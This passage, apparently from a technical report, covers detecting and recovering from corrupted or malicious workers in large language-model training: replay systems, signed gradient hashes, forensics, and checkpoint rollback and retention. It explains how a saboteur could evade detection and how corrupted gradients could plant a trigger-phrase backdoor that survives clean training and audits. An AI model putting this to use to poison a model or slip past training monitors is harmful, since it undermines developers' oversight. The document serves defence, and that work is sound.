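The team's own system, SDCHunter, replays the exact model, data and communication order that preceded the alarm. Both the original run and the replay must be deterministic, so the engineers disabled automatic tuning, fixed the number of communication channels, and rewrote operations whose results depended on timing. Time per step differed by less than 0.01%, and debugging took 70% less time. Elsen and colleagues say the slowdown from deterministic training ranges from negligible to large, depending on the hardware and software. Meta's engineers made a single-server test deterministic partly by switching off optimisations for attention.

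SDCHunter first splits the data-parallel replicas into two halves and gives both the same data, so each replica has a twin that should produce identical results. It compares hashes of the signals between pipeline stages, which slows the replay by less than 4%. If twins disagree, a third copy on spare machines shows which one is wrong. This stage takes fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes without the suspect group within an hour.

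Engineers then compare the suspect group with a healthy one in much more detail while the main job continues. Hashing the output of every operation makes a run nearly eight times slower, but it reveals the first wrong result and the GPU that produced it. Such heavy measurement can also suppress the fault. Two defective GPUs made fewer errors when researchers monitored them closely.

SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues report that it detects 100% of the confirmed cases, but those cases are probably the same 40 GPUs, which would guarantee that result. All the percentages in the comparison are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be for a test set of 40. SDCHunter also detected 91% of the faults that the researchers injected, which is a more informative result.

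### Where an adversary breaks the procedure

Replay works on faulty GPUs because the defect stays in the hardware. Every incident that AEGIS found recurred on the same GPU, so engineers could keep testing until the fault reappeared. A malicious worker may have healthy hardware, so replay may not reproduce the corruption.

| Step in the procedure | Result with a faulty GPU | Result with a malicious worker |
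|---|---|---|
| Vendor diagnostics and stress tests | Find a minority of defects | Pass, because the chip works |
| Deterministic job on every node | One node eventually gives a different answer | All nodes may agree |
| Two-way replay in groups | The group containing the fault fails each time | No group may fail, or several may |
| Twin replicas with the same data | The faulty twin differs when the error recurs | The twins may match |
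| Restart after clean tests | The fault may return later | The worker rejoins the run |

NVIDIA's rerun tool has a similar weakness. It labels an error transient if the same GPU doesn't repeat it, and persistent if the same GPU repeats it but another GPU doesn't. A malicious worker could receive either label. Even with ordinary faults, the transient label is weak evidence that a GPU is healthy, because the tool would usually give that label to the permanent fault that appeared in one run out of 50.

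A deterministic replay can still reveal an error in the original run. If the worker sends the same corrupted gradient again, that gradient will differ from the one sent by a twin processing the same data. If the worker sends a correct gradient, the replay won't match the losses and weights recorded in the original run. In that case, the engineers know which step went wrong but need a record of what each worker sent at that step to identify the one responsible.

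### Recording what each worker sent

Several proposals check a worker's recorded output against a separate calculation. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), each worker publishes a hash of its gradient before other workers know whether they will check it. If a peer repeats the calculation and gets a different hash, the group bans the worker. This works only if the checking peer is honest.

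*Verde* (2025) addresses a dispute between two trainers that claim to have run the same program. A referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first interval in which they differ. The trainers rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints until the referee has narrowed the dispute to a single step. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) also requires an auditor to prove the exact step in dispute. It saves storage by recording hashes of the weights instead of the weights. Both methods deal with whole training runs, so in a cluster they would identify the step but not the worker.

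The machines in a ring all-reduce could supply the missing record if each stored a hash of every partial sum it received, signed by the sender. If an alarm went off later, trusted machines would recompute that step's gradients and rebuild the partial sums in the same order. The recorded hashes would match the recomputed ones until the malicious worker added its contribution, and every later hash for that part of the gradient would differ. The signatures would prevent a neighbour from inventing a false record.

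The storage this needs depends on the size of the run. The 54-day Llama 3 run, which trained 405 billion weights on 16,384 GPUs according to Wan and colleagues, gives a rough scale. If, hypothetically, those GPUs formed 128 replicas and each step took 20 seconds, the normal step time Meta reports for its larger cluster, the run would have about 233,000 steps.

| What the operator stores | One step | Last 1,000 steps | Whole run |
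|---|---|---|---|
| Every replica's full gradient | 207 TB | 207 PB | 48 EB |
| The averaged gradient | 1.6 TB | 1.6 PB | 378 PB |
| A million-entry sketch from each GPU | 66 GB | 66 TB | 15 PB |
| A hash of every partial sum | 67 MB | 67 GB | 16 TB |
| One hash from each GPU | 0.5 MB | 0.5 GB | 0.12 TB |

Storing every gradient is impractical, but hashes for the whole run would fit on a few disks. Hashes show only whether two gradients match. Sketches can also show how large the difference was and roughly which way it pointed, which would help engineers judge whether it mattered.

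To repeat a calculation, the trusted machines need the text that the worker processed, the random seeds, the exact software and the weights at that step, in addition to the hashes. A checkpoint with weights and optimizer state takes about 4.9 TB at 32-bit precision, and saving one every 1,000 steps would add about 1.1 PB over the run.

Recomputing every step since the last checkpoint could be slow. A trusted group of 128 GPUs, enough for one replica, would take 43 minutes to recompute all 128 replicas' gradients for one step, or about a month for 1,000 steps. If the operator had kept the averaged gradients, the group could instead apply them to the checkpoint to reconstruct the weights at any recent step. Checking 100 steps from one suspect replica would then take about half an hour, plus the time needed to load and apply the averages. A per-worker statistic is therefore useful for choosing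 which worker to check, even when it isn't strong enough evidence to justify removing it.

The trusted machines also have to match the original hardware. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) tested two Apple laptops and two Linux servers with different processor types, all running matching software. Exact gradient hashes differed between every pair of machine types. A fingerprint that tolerates small differences matched in all cases, but it would also accept deliberate errors smaller than its tolerance.

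Trusted machines could also recompute a random sample of steps from unsuspected workers, but Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that sampling can miss attacks that cause their damage within a few steps.

### Deciding whether to exclude a machine

An operator can make two mistakes, keeping a bad machine or removing a good one. Let $p$ be the probability that the machine is bad, $C_{\text{keep}}$ the cost of leaving a bad machine in the run, and $C_{\text{remove}}$ the cost of removing a good one. Removing the machine has the lower expected cost when

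$$p\,C_{\text{keep}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{remove}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{C_{\text{remove}}}{C_{\text{remove}}+C_{\text{keep}}}$$

If keeping a bad machine does 100 times as much harm as removing a good one, the operator should remove any machine that is more than about 1% likely to be bad.

AEGIS's weaker alarms show how uncertain the evidence can be. Besides its confirmed reports, AEGIS issues a warning when one worker's checksum error is far larger than those of comparable workers, for example by a factor of a million. Lei and colleagues describe what happened after 21 such warnings:

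- Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults.
- Six came from a single GPU over one month, and the existing diagnostic tools could not reproduce a fault on it.
- Three came from different GPUs during the warm-up phase, when unusual values are common.
- The researchers don't explain the remaining one.

An operator who removed a GPU after every warning would have been right at least 52% of the time, far above the 1% threshold. The GPU with six warnings is harder to judge because its tests were clean. The repeated warnings make a false alarm unlikely, but an operator who required a reproduced fault would have kept the GPU in the cluster. A malicious worker could also trigger repeated warnings and pass the tests.

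Passing a test should therefore count for little when deciding whether to return a machine to training. Suppose an operator thinks a GPU is 50% likely to be defective and runs the vendor tools that found 30% of defects. If the GPU passes, the probability of a defect falls only to 41%. If the operator suspects an adversary instead, a pass barely changes the probability.

Lei and colleagues tested this on a GPU with a known memory fault. The GPU passed every offline test immediately after a reboot. A month later, AEGIS detected corruption on it again and the diagnostic tool reported the same fault as before, so the reboot had not repaired the hardware.

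Even a definite mismatch doesn't always mean that the machine is bad. Because of a bug, ByteDance's training software once read invalid data and wrote outside its allotted memory, which triggered the same AEGIS alarm as a hardware fault. Zheng and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which engineers suspected a correct line of code because it crashed after a defective GPU had miscounted some tokens.

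Removing some healthy machines along with the faulty ones is acceptable if there are enough spares. In one 9,600-GPU job, ByteRobust removed pipeline groups of eight machines at a time, though usually only one or two were faulty. Wan and colleagues accept this because the job restarts sooner. They also describe keeping four spares for a 1,024-machine job, where removing a single group of eight would leave the job four machines short. An adversary who can make honest workers look guilty could therefore exhaust the spares under a quick-removal policy, and each false accusation would also draw attention away from the machine responsible.

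Operators can remove a suspect machine from the run, keep it powered on and isolated, and investigate it while training continues on other machines. SDCHunter already separates removal from investigation for hardware faults. When the machine might be malicious, operators should also prevent the usual repair process from wiping it and returning it to the pool.

### What replacing the node leaves behind

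Draining a node means stopping its work and preventing the scheduler from assigning it more. Replacing the node fixes the problem if the cause is a defective chip. It also removes an adversary who has access only to that node, provided nobody later returns the machine to service with altered firmware or files.

The adversary may instead have tampered with something that many nodes share. ByteRobust speeds up recovery by installing the software image and libraries on spare machines in advance, but if the image is compromised, the replacement node has the same compromise as the one it replaced. A clean self-check doesn't rule this out, since the check may come from the same image.

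If the adversary logs in with a stolen account or key that other nodes also accept, replacing one node does not cut off access to the rest. Operators have to revoke the credentials and find out where else someone used them. An adversary who controls the scheduler can also choose where jobs run, change their settings, or assign a compromised machine to the run again. Operators then need to rebuild the scheduler from a trusted source before they can rely on its list of excluded machines.

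Other recovery shortcuts also assume that only the hardware is at fault. When engineers change the training code, ByteRobust can restart the job without rebuilding the software environment on each machine. Wan and colleagues found this to be 11 times faster than requeuing the whole job, but any malicious program in that environment could survive the restart. ByteRobust can also undo recent code changes, which would remove a malicious change only if it was among them.

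Moving the suspect's work to another machine can help narrow down the source. If the deviation stays with the original machine, the cause is probably on that node. If it moves with the rank number or the data, the cause is more likely the settings, scheduler or data source. If it appears on several nodes with the same image, the image is a likely cause. An adversary may stop sending wrong values during this comparison, so a deviation that disappears proves little.

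### Evidence to save before wiping the machine

Rebooting or reinstalling a node destroys evidence. Operators should disconnect the node from the training network but leave it running, then copy its memory before running diagnostics, because the tests can overwrite it. Meta's debugging telemetry, for example, usually takes up less than 1 MB per GPU and is stored temporarily in the server's main memory, so a reboot would erase it.

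The other workers and the scheduler hold evidence too, and operators should copy it to storage that the suspect node and its credentials cannot change. For a possible adversary, the collection should include:

- the contents of the server's memory, with its running processes and open network connections, and the GPU's memory if the tools allow it;
- the signed hashes or sketches of what the worker sent, as recorded by its neighbours;
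- the last checkpoint before the suspected step, along with the exact text, random seeds, communication order and settings for the steps that followed;
- a copy of the disk and software image, the versions of the code, drivers and firmware, and hashes of each;
- login records, credential use, administrative commands and the scheduler's history of which job ran on which physical machine;
- kernel, GPU and network-switch logs with timestamps, as Kambli recommends for hardware faults;
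- serial numbers and the node's position in the run, including its replica, pipeline stage and neighbours in the all-reduce;
- every alarm and test result, including the tests that the machine passed.

Engineers can use the checkpoint and data to repeat the disputed calculation, and the neighbours' records to see what the worker sent. Login and scheduler records help them find other machines that the person controlling the worker could reach. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the workload that triggered an alarm because a rare fault may reappear only after many replays. The same records would let investigators check a malicious worker's past output without relying on its behaviour in a new test.

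## Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the corruption

Removing a bad machine stops new errors from entering the average, but earlier corrupted updates have already changed the weights, and every later update started from those changed weights. Operators usually undo this damage by restoring a checkpoint and training again from there. This works only if they still have a checkpoint from before the first corrupted update and know which one it is.

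### What corrupted updates leave behind

AdamW's two running averages, $m$ and $v$, forget a bad gradient fairly quickly. For an average with decay rate $\beta$, the number of steps until only 1% of the gradient's original contribution remains is

$$k=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln\beta}$$

At the usual settings, this takes 44 steps for $m$ ($\beta_1=0.9$) and about 4,600 for $v$ ($\beta_2=0.999$). At 10,000 steps a day, 4,600 steps take about 11 hours. With the K2 Team's $\beta_2$ of 0.95, $v$ needs only 90 steps.

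A very large gradient affects training for longer. Suppose that, even after averaging and clipping, one entry of the gradient is 1,000 times its usual size. That weight's $v$ rises to about 1,000 times its normal level. Because AdamW divides each step by the square root of $v$, the weight moves about 30 times too slowly once $m$ has recovered. It still moves at half its normal speed 5,800 steps after the spike.

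Altenbernd and colleagues mention an existing proposal to reset the momentum of parameters whose gradients spike. They leave open whether it would help against hardware corruption, which can affect many parameters at once and so could trigger many resets.

Resetting the optimizer would not repair the weights. Weight decay pulls them towards zero, but very slowly. With the peak learning rate of 0.0002 and decay constant of 0.01 that Altenbernd and colleagues used for their largest model, decay alone would take about 350,000 steps to halve a weight. Ordinary gradients push a corrupted weight back only if the change raises the loss on the training text. A change that matters only after a rare trigger phrase hardly raises that loss, so ordinary training is unlikely to reverse it.

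### What a rollback restores

A complete rollback restores the weights, $m$ and $v$, the step count, the random number generator states and the run's position in the data. The step count determines the learning rate and AdamW's bias correction for $m$ and $v$, which start at zero.

If a checkpoint lacks the optimizer state, AdamW restarts with empty averages. Its first update then moves every weight by a full learning rate, however small the gradient $g$ is, because

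$$\frac{\hat m_1}{\sqrt{\hat v_1}}=\frac{g}{|g|}=\pm 1$$

If the checkpoint lacks Adam's moment estimates, they restart from zero. With Adam's default settings, the first step is then about four times the usual size when gradients are mostly noise. If the checkpoint lacks the data position, the model may read some text twice and skip other text, and engineers can't compare the new run with the old one step by step.

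Let $s$ be the step of the first corrupted update. Operators need a complete checkpoint saved before step $s$. An alarm gives only an upper bound on $s$, so the newest checkpoint from before the alarm may already be corrupted.

Lei and colleagues designed AEGIS to report a confirmed fault quickly so that training can resume from the previous checkpoint. That checkpoint is early enough if the detected error was the first one. But AEGIS runs some of its checks on only a sample of operations, so a faulty GPU can make several errors before a check catches one. If a detector catches each error with probability $q$, it misses an average of $(1-q)/q$ errors before catching one. If $q$ is 10%, for example, it misses nine on average, and rolling back half an hour might remove none of them.

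### What late detection costs

On a cluster of $N$ GPUs, the work that a rollback discards is at most

$$N(L+\Delta)$$

where $L$ is the detection latency and $\Delta$ is the time between the checkpoints that still exist. Suppose a run on 10,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, and the operators notice a fault within an hour. The last clean checkpoint is at most 30 minutes older than the fault, so they lose at most an hour and a half of training, or 15,000 GPU-hours.

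Suppose a malicious worker starts sending wrong values on day 20 and the operators find out on day 62. If they kept one checkpoint a day, they have to return to the one from the end of day 19 and discard 43 days of training, or about 10.3 million GPU-hours.

The quick rollback costs about $18,000 and the late one about $12.5 million at Dolatabadi and colleagues' price of $1.21 an hour for a cloud worker. Newer training GPUs probably cost more, but the late rollback would still cost nearly 700 times as much as the quick one.

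The usual efficiency measures would not count this loss until someone discovered the corruption. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analyse 11 months of data from two Meta clusters. They measure a run's effective training time ratio, the share of its elapsed time, including time in the queue, that produced useful progress. Time spent saving checkpoints, restarting, or retraining from the last checkpoint does not count as progress, but all training up to that checkpoint does. In the example, only 19 of the 62 days would count after the rollback, a ratio of 31% before any other losses.

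Zheng and colleagues estimated how the cost grows when a faulty GPU rarely makes a visible error. The rate in their table is how often the fault visibly changes the loss curve, and the last two columns give the cost as a share of a full training run.

| Rate of visible errors | Expected steps | Corrupted checkpoints | Retraining | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 1 | At most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
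| 10% | About 10 | At most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% | About 100 | About 1 | 0.110% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | At least 1 | 1.51% | 29% |
| 0.01% | About 10,000 | At least 10 | 1.51% | 290% |

At the lowest rate, finding one defective GPU by repeating the workload would take as much computing as training about three complete models. The researchers call the estimates optimistic and say the real overhead is much higher. The final retraining figure looks especially low because the first three rows fit a fixed 0.01% plus 0.001% per step, which would give about 10% for 10,000 steps. The table doesn't cover a malicious worker whose errors never visibly change the loss.

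Using more compute for detection can save compute overall by reducing the risk of a late rollback. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, runs every operation twice and compares the results. It reduces the overhead by reusing the recomputation that training software already does to save memory, and by using idle GPU time. On up to 32 GPUs, the overhead was 3% to 14% compared with unprotected training.

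The 62-day run uses 14.9 million GPU-hours, and running everything twice would add between 0.45 and 2.1 million. If duplication reliably prevented the 10.3-million-hour rollback, it would save GPU-hours on average when the chance of needing that rollback was above 4% to 20%, depending on the overhead. This calculation is reasonable for defective chips, but duplication would not catch a malicious worker that made the same change in both copies or changed the gradient after the comparison.

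### How many old checkpoints to keep

Operators usually choose how often to save checkpoints based on crashes. Kokolis and colleagues note that the mean time between failures, $M$, can help set the schedule. If each save takes time $\delta$, a common approximation for the best interval is $\sqrt{2\delta M}$. Zheng and colleagues cite a failure about every 2.8 hours for Meta's 16,000-GPU runs. With a one-minute save, the formula gives an interval of about 18 minutes.

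A crash is obvious immediately, so the latest checkpoint is usually enough to recover from it. Corruption can take much longer to find, and rolling back requires a checkpoint from before it began. In the earlier example with running totals and million-row sketches, the monitor needed 71,000 steps to detect a weak, constant bias. That is about a week at 10,000 steps a day, so a developer who kept only the last two days of checkpoints would have no clean one left. An audit of the finished model could reveal a problem even later, so developers should keep some checkpoints from across the whole run until the audits are over.

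The best spacing for these long-term checkpoints depends on how likely a late rollback is. Let $p$ be that probability, $T$ the length of the run, $a$ the cost of storing one checkpoint and $r$ the price of a GPU-hour. On average, corruption starts halfway between two checkpoints, so a rollback also discards $\Delta/2$ of clean training. The expected cost is

$$\frac{T}{\Delta}\,a+pNr\,\frac{\Delta}{2}$$

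and the spacing that minimises it is

$$\Delta^*=\sqrt{\frac{2Ta}{pNr}}$$

In the example, $T$ is 1,488 hours and the cluster costs $12,100 an hour. Suppose storing one checkpoint costs $200, a made-up figure. If the chance of a late rollback is 1%, the best spacing between checkpoints is about three days. At 10% it is about 22 hours, so one checkpoint a day is sensible for an operator who takes sabotage seriously.

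Recent checkpoints should be closer together because operators use them much more often. The table shows one possible schedule at the end of the 62-day run.

| Age of checkpoint | Spacing | Number kept | Clean training lost to the spacing, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | 30 minutes | 48 | 5,000 GPU-hours |
| 1 to 7 days | 6 hours | 24 | 60,000 GPU-hours |
| Over 7 days | 1 day | 55 | 240,000 GPU-hours |

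This comes to 127 checkpoints. For a model with 405 billion weights, each checkpoint takes about 4.9 TB, so all 127 would fill about 620 TB. Keeping every half-hourly checkpoint would mean storing 2,976 of them, or nearly 15 PB.

The two save intervals in NVIDIA's training software already allow something similar. The Allen Institute for AI must also have kept at least the 50 checkpoints it scored when choosing benchmarks for Olmo 3.

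### How existing systems roll back

In the Meta clusters, the scheduler runs health checks on each node every five minutes. After a serious failure, it removes the node and automatically puts the job back in the queue. The training program has to save and reload its own checkpoints, which go to storage that outlasts the job.

*Gemini* (2023), which is unrelated to Google's model, speeds up recovery by keeping checkpoints in memory. Lei and colleagues point out that such systems don't address silent corruption. These systems restore a recent state faster, which is useless if that state is already wrong. Copies in the training machines' memory are also a poor archive, because a suspect machine may hold part of them.

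Zheng and colleagues also tested a trigger that He and colleagues proposed in 2023. It compares the optimizer's running averages, and similar averages inside some normalisation layers, with limits derived from the model and batch size. For AdamW's $m$, the limit is 20 times the largest standard deviation that He and colleagues expect. If a value exceeds its limit, the software repeats the two most recent steps instead of loading an old checkpoint.

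This trigger caught half of the confirmed defective GPUs in Zheng et al.'s test, twice as many as a loss or gradient-norm alarm. It also caught 33% of injected faults, after an average of 25 steps, and slowed training by 1%. Repeating two steps can't undo an error that entered 25 steps earlier. He et al. had concluded from experiments on much smaller models that the warning signs always appear within two steps.

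Altenbernd and colleagues doubt that the limits suit language models, whose gradients vary widely and can be extreme during healthy training. They add that the trigger doesn't distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones, so any value over the limit causes a rollback. A malicious worker that kept its errors small would stay far below a limit of 20 standard deviations.

The practitioner's note *Silent data corruption* describes a test in which engineers restore a checkpoint to see whether an anomaly returns. The test can mislead if the checkpoint already contains the corruption. Damaged weights can make the loss spike again on healthy machines, and the engineers may then blame the data or the model's design.

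SDCHunter, the system by Zheng and colleagues, resumes training from the "latest verified checkpoint", but the researchers don't explain how they verify one. Comparing twin replicas can't verify a checkpoint, because both twins load the same file. Two healthy twins will agree even if that file is already corrupted.

### Finding the first corrupted update

Retraining can reveal when the corruption started if both runs are deterministic. The operators restore a checkpoint they believe is clean, replace the removed worker with a trusted machine, and train on the same text in the same order. After every step, they compare a hash of the weights with the hash the original run recorded for that step.

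If the replay's hashes match the original run's for 3,000 steps and then differ, the original run probably received a corrupted update at step 3,001. If they differ at the first step, the worker was already sending wrong values and the checkpoint is probably too recent. The operators will have lost only minutes and can try an earlier checkpoint. Matching hashes don't prove that the checkpoint is clean, because the worker could have corrupted earlier steps and then sent correct values for a while.

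Comparing hashes requires the same number of replicas as before. Resuming on the remaining healthy machines, as SDCHunter does, restarts training sooner but changes the average across replicas, so the hashes no longer match.

Sometimes the first sign of corruption is a strange behaviour in the model, such as writing insecure code after a particular phrase. The operators can run a binary search over old checkpoints for that behaviour, which takes about six rounds of testing for 62 daily checkpoints. This works only if the behaviour stayed in the model once it appeared. The behaviour may become measurable only after many corrupted updates, so the last clean checkpoint could be considerably older than the last one that passes the test.

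The operators can use access records to choose a more cautious date. They can return to the last checkpoint before the machine joined the run, or before the first login they can't explain. In the example, each additional day rolled back discards 240,000 GPU-hours of training, worth about $290,000.

### When no clean checkpoint is available

If the operators have no checkpoint they trust, they can continue with the current model, retrain from the start, or try to train the damage out. The choice depends mostly on whether the damage fades.

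Some general damage fades. Altenbernd and colleagues found that the loss rose less and recovered sooner after shorter faults. But Xia and colleagues found that some attention faults barely changed the loss but left lasting damage. In several of He and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was still low after twice the normal number of training steps.

*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* compares training on defective hardware with the same training on healthy hardware. The impact of the corruption depended strongly on how stable training was and on how the loss changes around the current weights. The recovery time in one run is therefore a poor guide to the recovery time in another.

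Continuing takes little extra compute if the corruption only slowed learning. If it made 42 days of training 1% less effective, about ten more hours of training would make up the difference. That is about 100,000 GPU-hours, a hundredth of what the late rollback would use. Most faults in the hardware studies did less harm than that, so a developer worried only about average quality would usually do better to continue training.

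A hidden behaviour, however, may persist through extra training on ordinary text. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further clean training made the backdoor more precise and therefore harder to find by accident.

Training out a specific behaviour requires knowing what it is. Even then, it is hard to confirm that the training worked, as the low success rates on the hardest *AuditBench* models suggest. A developer could train a model until it passes every known test, and the behaviour could still remain under other conditions.

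Retraining from the beginning removes the worker's effect on the weights if the adversary no longer has access. In the example, it would repeat all 14.9 million GPU-hours and cost $18 million at the same price. Rolling back to day 19 would save about $5.5 million of that if the operators could trust the checkpoint.

The potential harm has to be large to justify either choice on cost alone. If the operators see a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, the $12.5 million rollback is worthwhile only if that behaviour would cause more than $250 million of harm. It might cause that much in a model that will write code or control other systems. The 5% would be a guess, though, because none of the hardware studies measured how often gradient corruption produces such behaviour.

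Before deciding whether to roll back, operators can sometimes reduce their uncertainty by having a small group of trusted workers recompute a sample of the suspect worker's past gradients while training continues on the current model. If the recomputed gradients match the records, the case for discarding weeks of work is weaker. If they don't, the operators can stop training before they spend more on a model they may have to abandon.

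### Protecting the checkpoint files

Workers write the checkpoint files, so a malicious worker may be able to damage a file even when the model in memory is clean. To detect this, several replicas on other machines can hash the same part of the weights and optimizer state, and a trusted process can compare their hashes with the saved file's hash.

This doesn't work when each worker holds a unique part of the model, as in fully sharded data parallelism, because no other worker can confirm that part. A trusted machine can instead start from the previous checkpoint, apply the averaged gradients and compare the result with the new file. For a model with 405 billion weights and 20-second steps, half an hour of averaged gradients takes up about 146 TB, which the operator could delete after each check. Something other than the worker that owns each part has to record that part's averages, or the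 worker could falsify both the record and the file.

A successful check shows only that the weights follow from the averaged gradients, so a checkpoint computed from a corrupted average also passes. Operators should therefore record which checks each checkpoint has passed instead of just labeling it "verified".

A worker with permission to write new checkpoints may also be able to overwrite old ones. To protect them, a separate service with its own credentials can copy each long-term checkpoint to storage where nobody can change a file before its retention period ends. The operator should store each file's hash somewhere else and check it before loading the file. Operators should also avoid file formats that can run code when opened, such as Python's pickle format, because restoring the model could otherwise give the adversary control of the new machines.

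### Resuming while the adversary still has access

A rollback returns the model to a clean state, but the same corruption can happen again if the adversary still controls a machine. Kokolis and colleagues describe "restart loops", in which a job repeatedly fails because the scheduler keeps giving it the same defective node. They aim never to let a bad node cause a second failure. However, a node returns to service once it passes its health checks, and a malicious node can pass them all because they look for problems such as memory errors and missing files.

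Automatic recovery may restart the job before anyone has investigated. When operators suspect sabotage, they should turn off automatic requeuing for that job and require a person to approve the machines it restarts on. They should also take the training code, settings and software image from a trusted source, since restoring a checkpoint leaves all of these unchanged.

An adversary could even benefit from rollbacks. If one large error a day triggered a quick rollback, the run would lose up to 15,000 GPU-hours each time, or about 6% of its daily compute. Operators can't treat every rollback as an attack, because the largest K2-Horizon model had 40 in 450,000 steps. But they can record which machines were present at each one and investigate any that appear unusually often.

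Operators should also keep the checkpoint they resumed from until they know how the adversary got in, even if the normal schedule would delete it sooner. If the resumed run is corrupted too, they will need a safe checkpoint to restart from.
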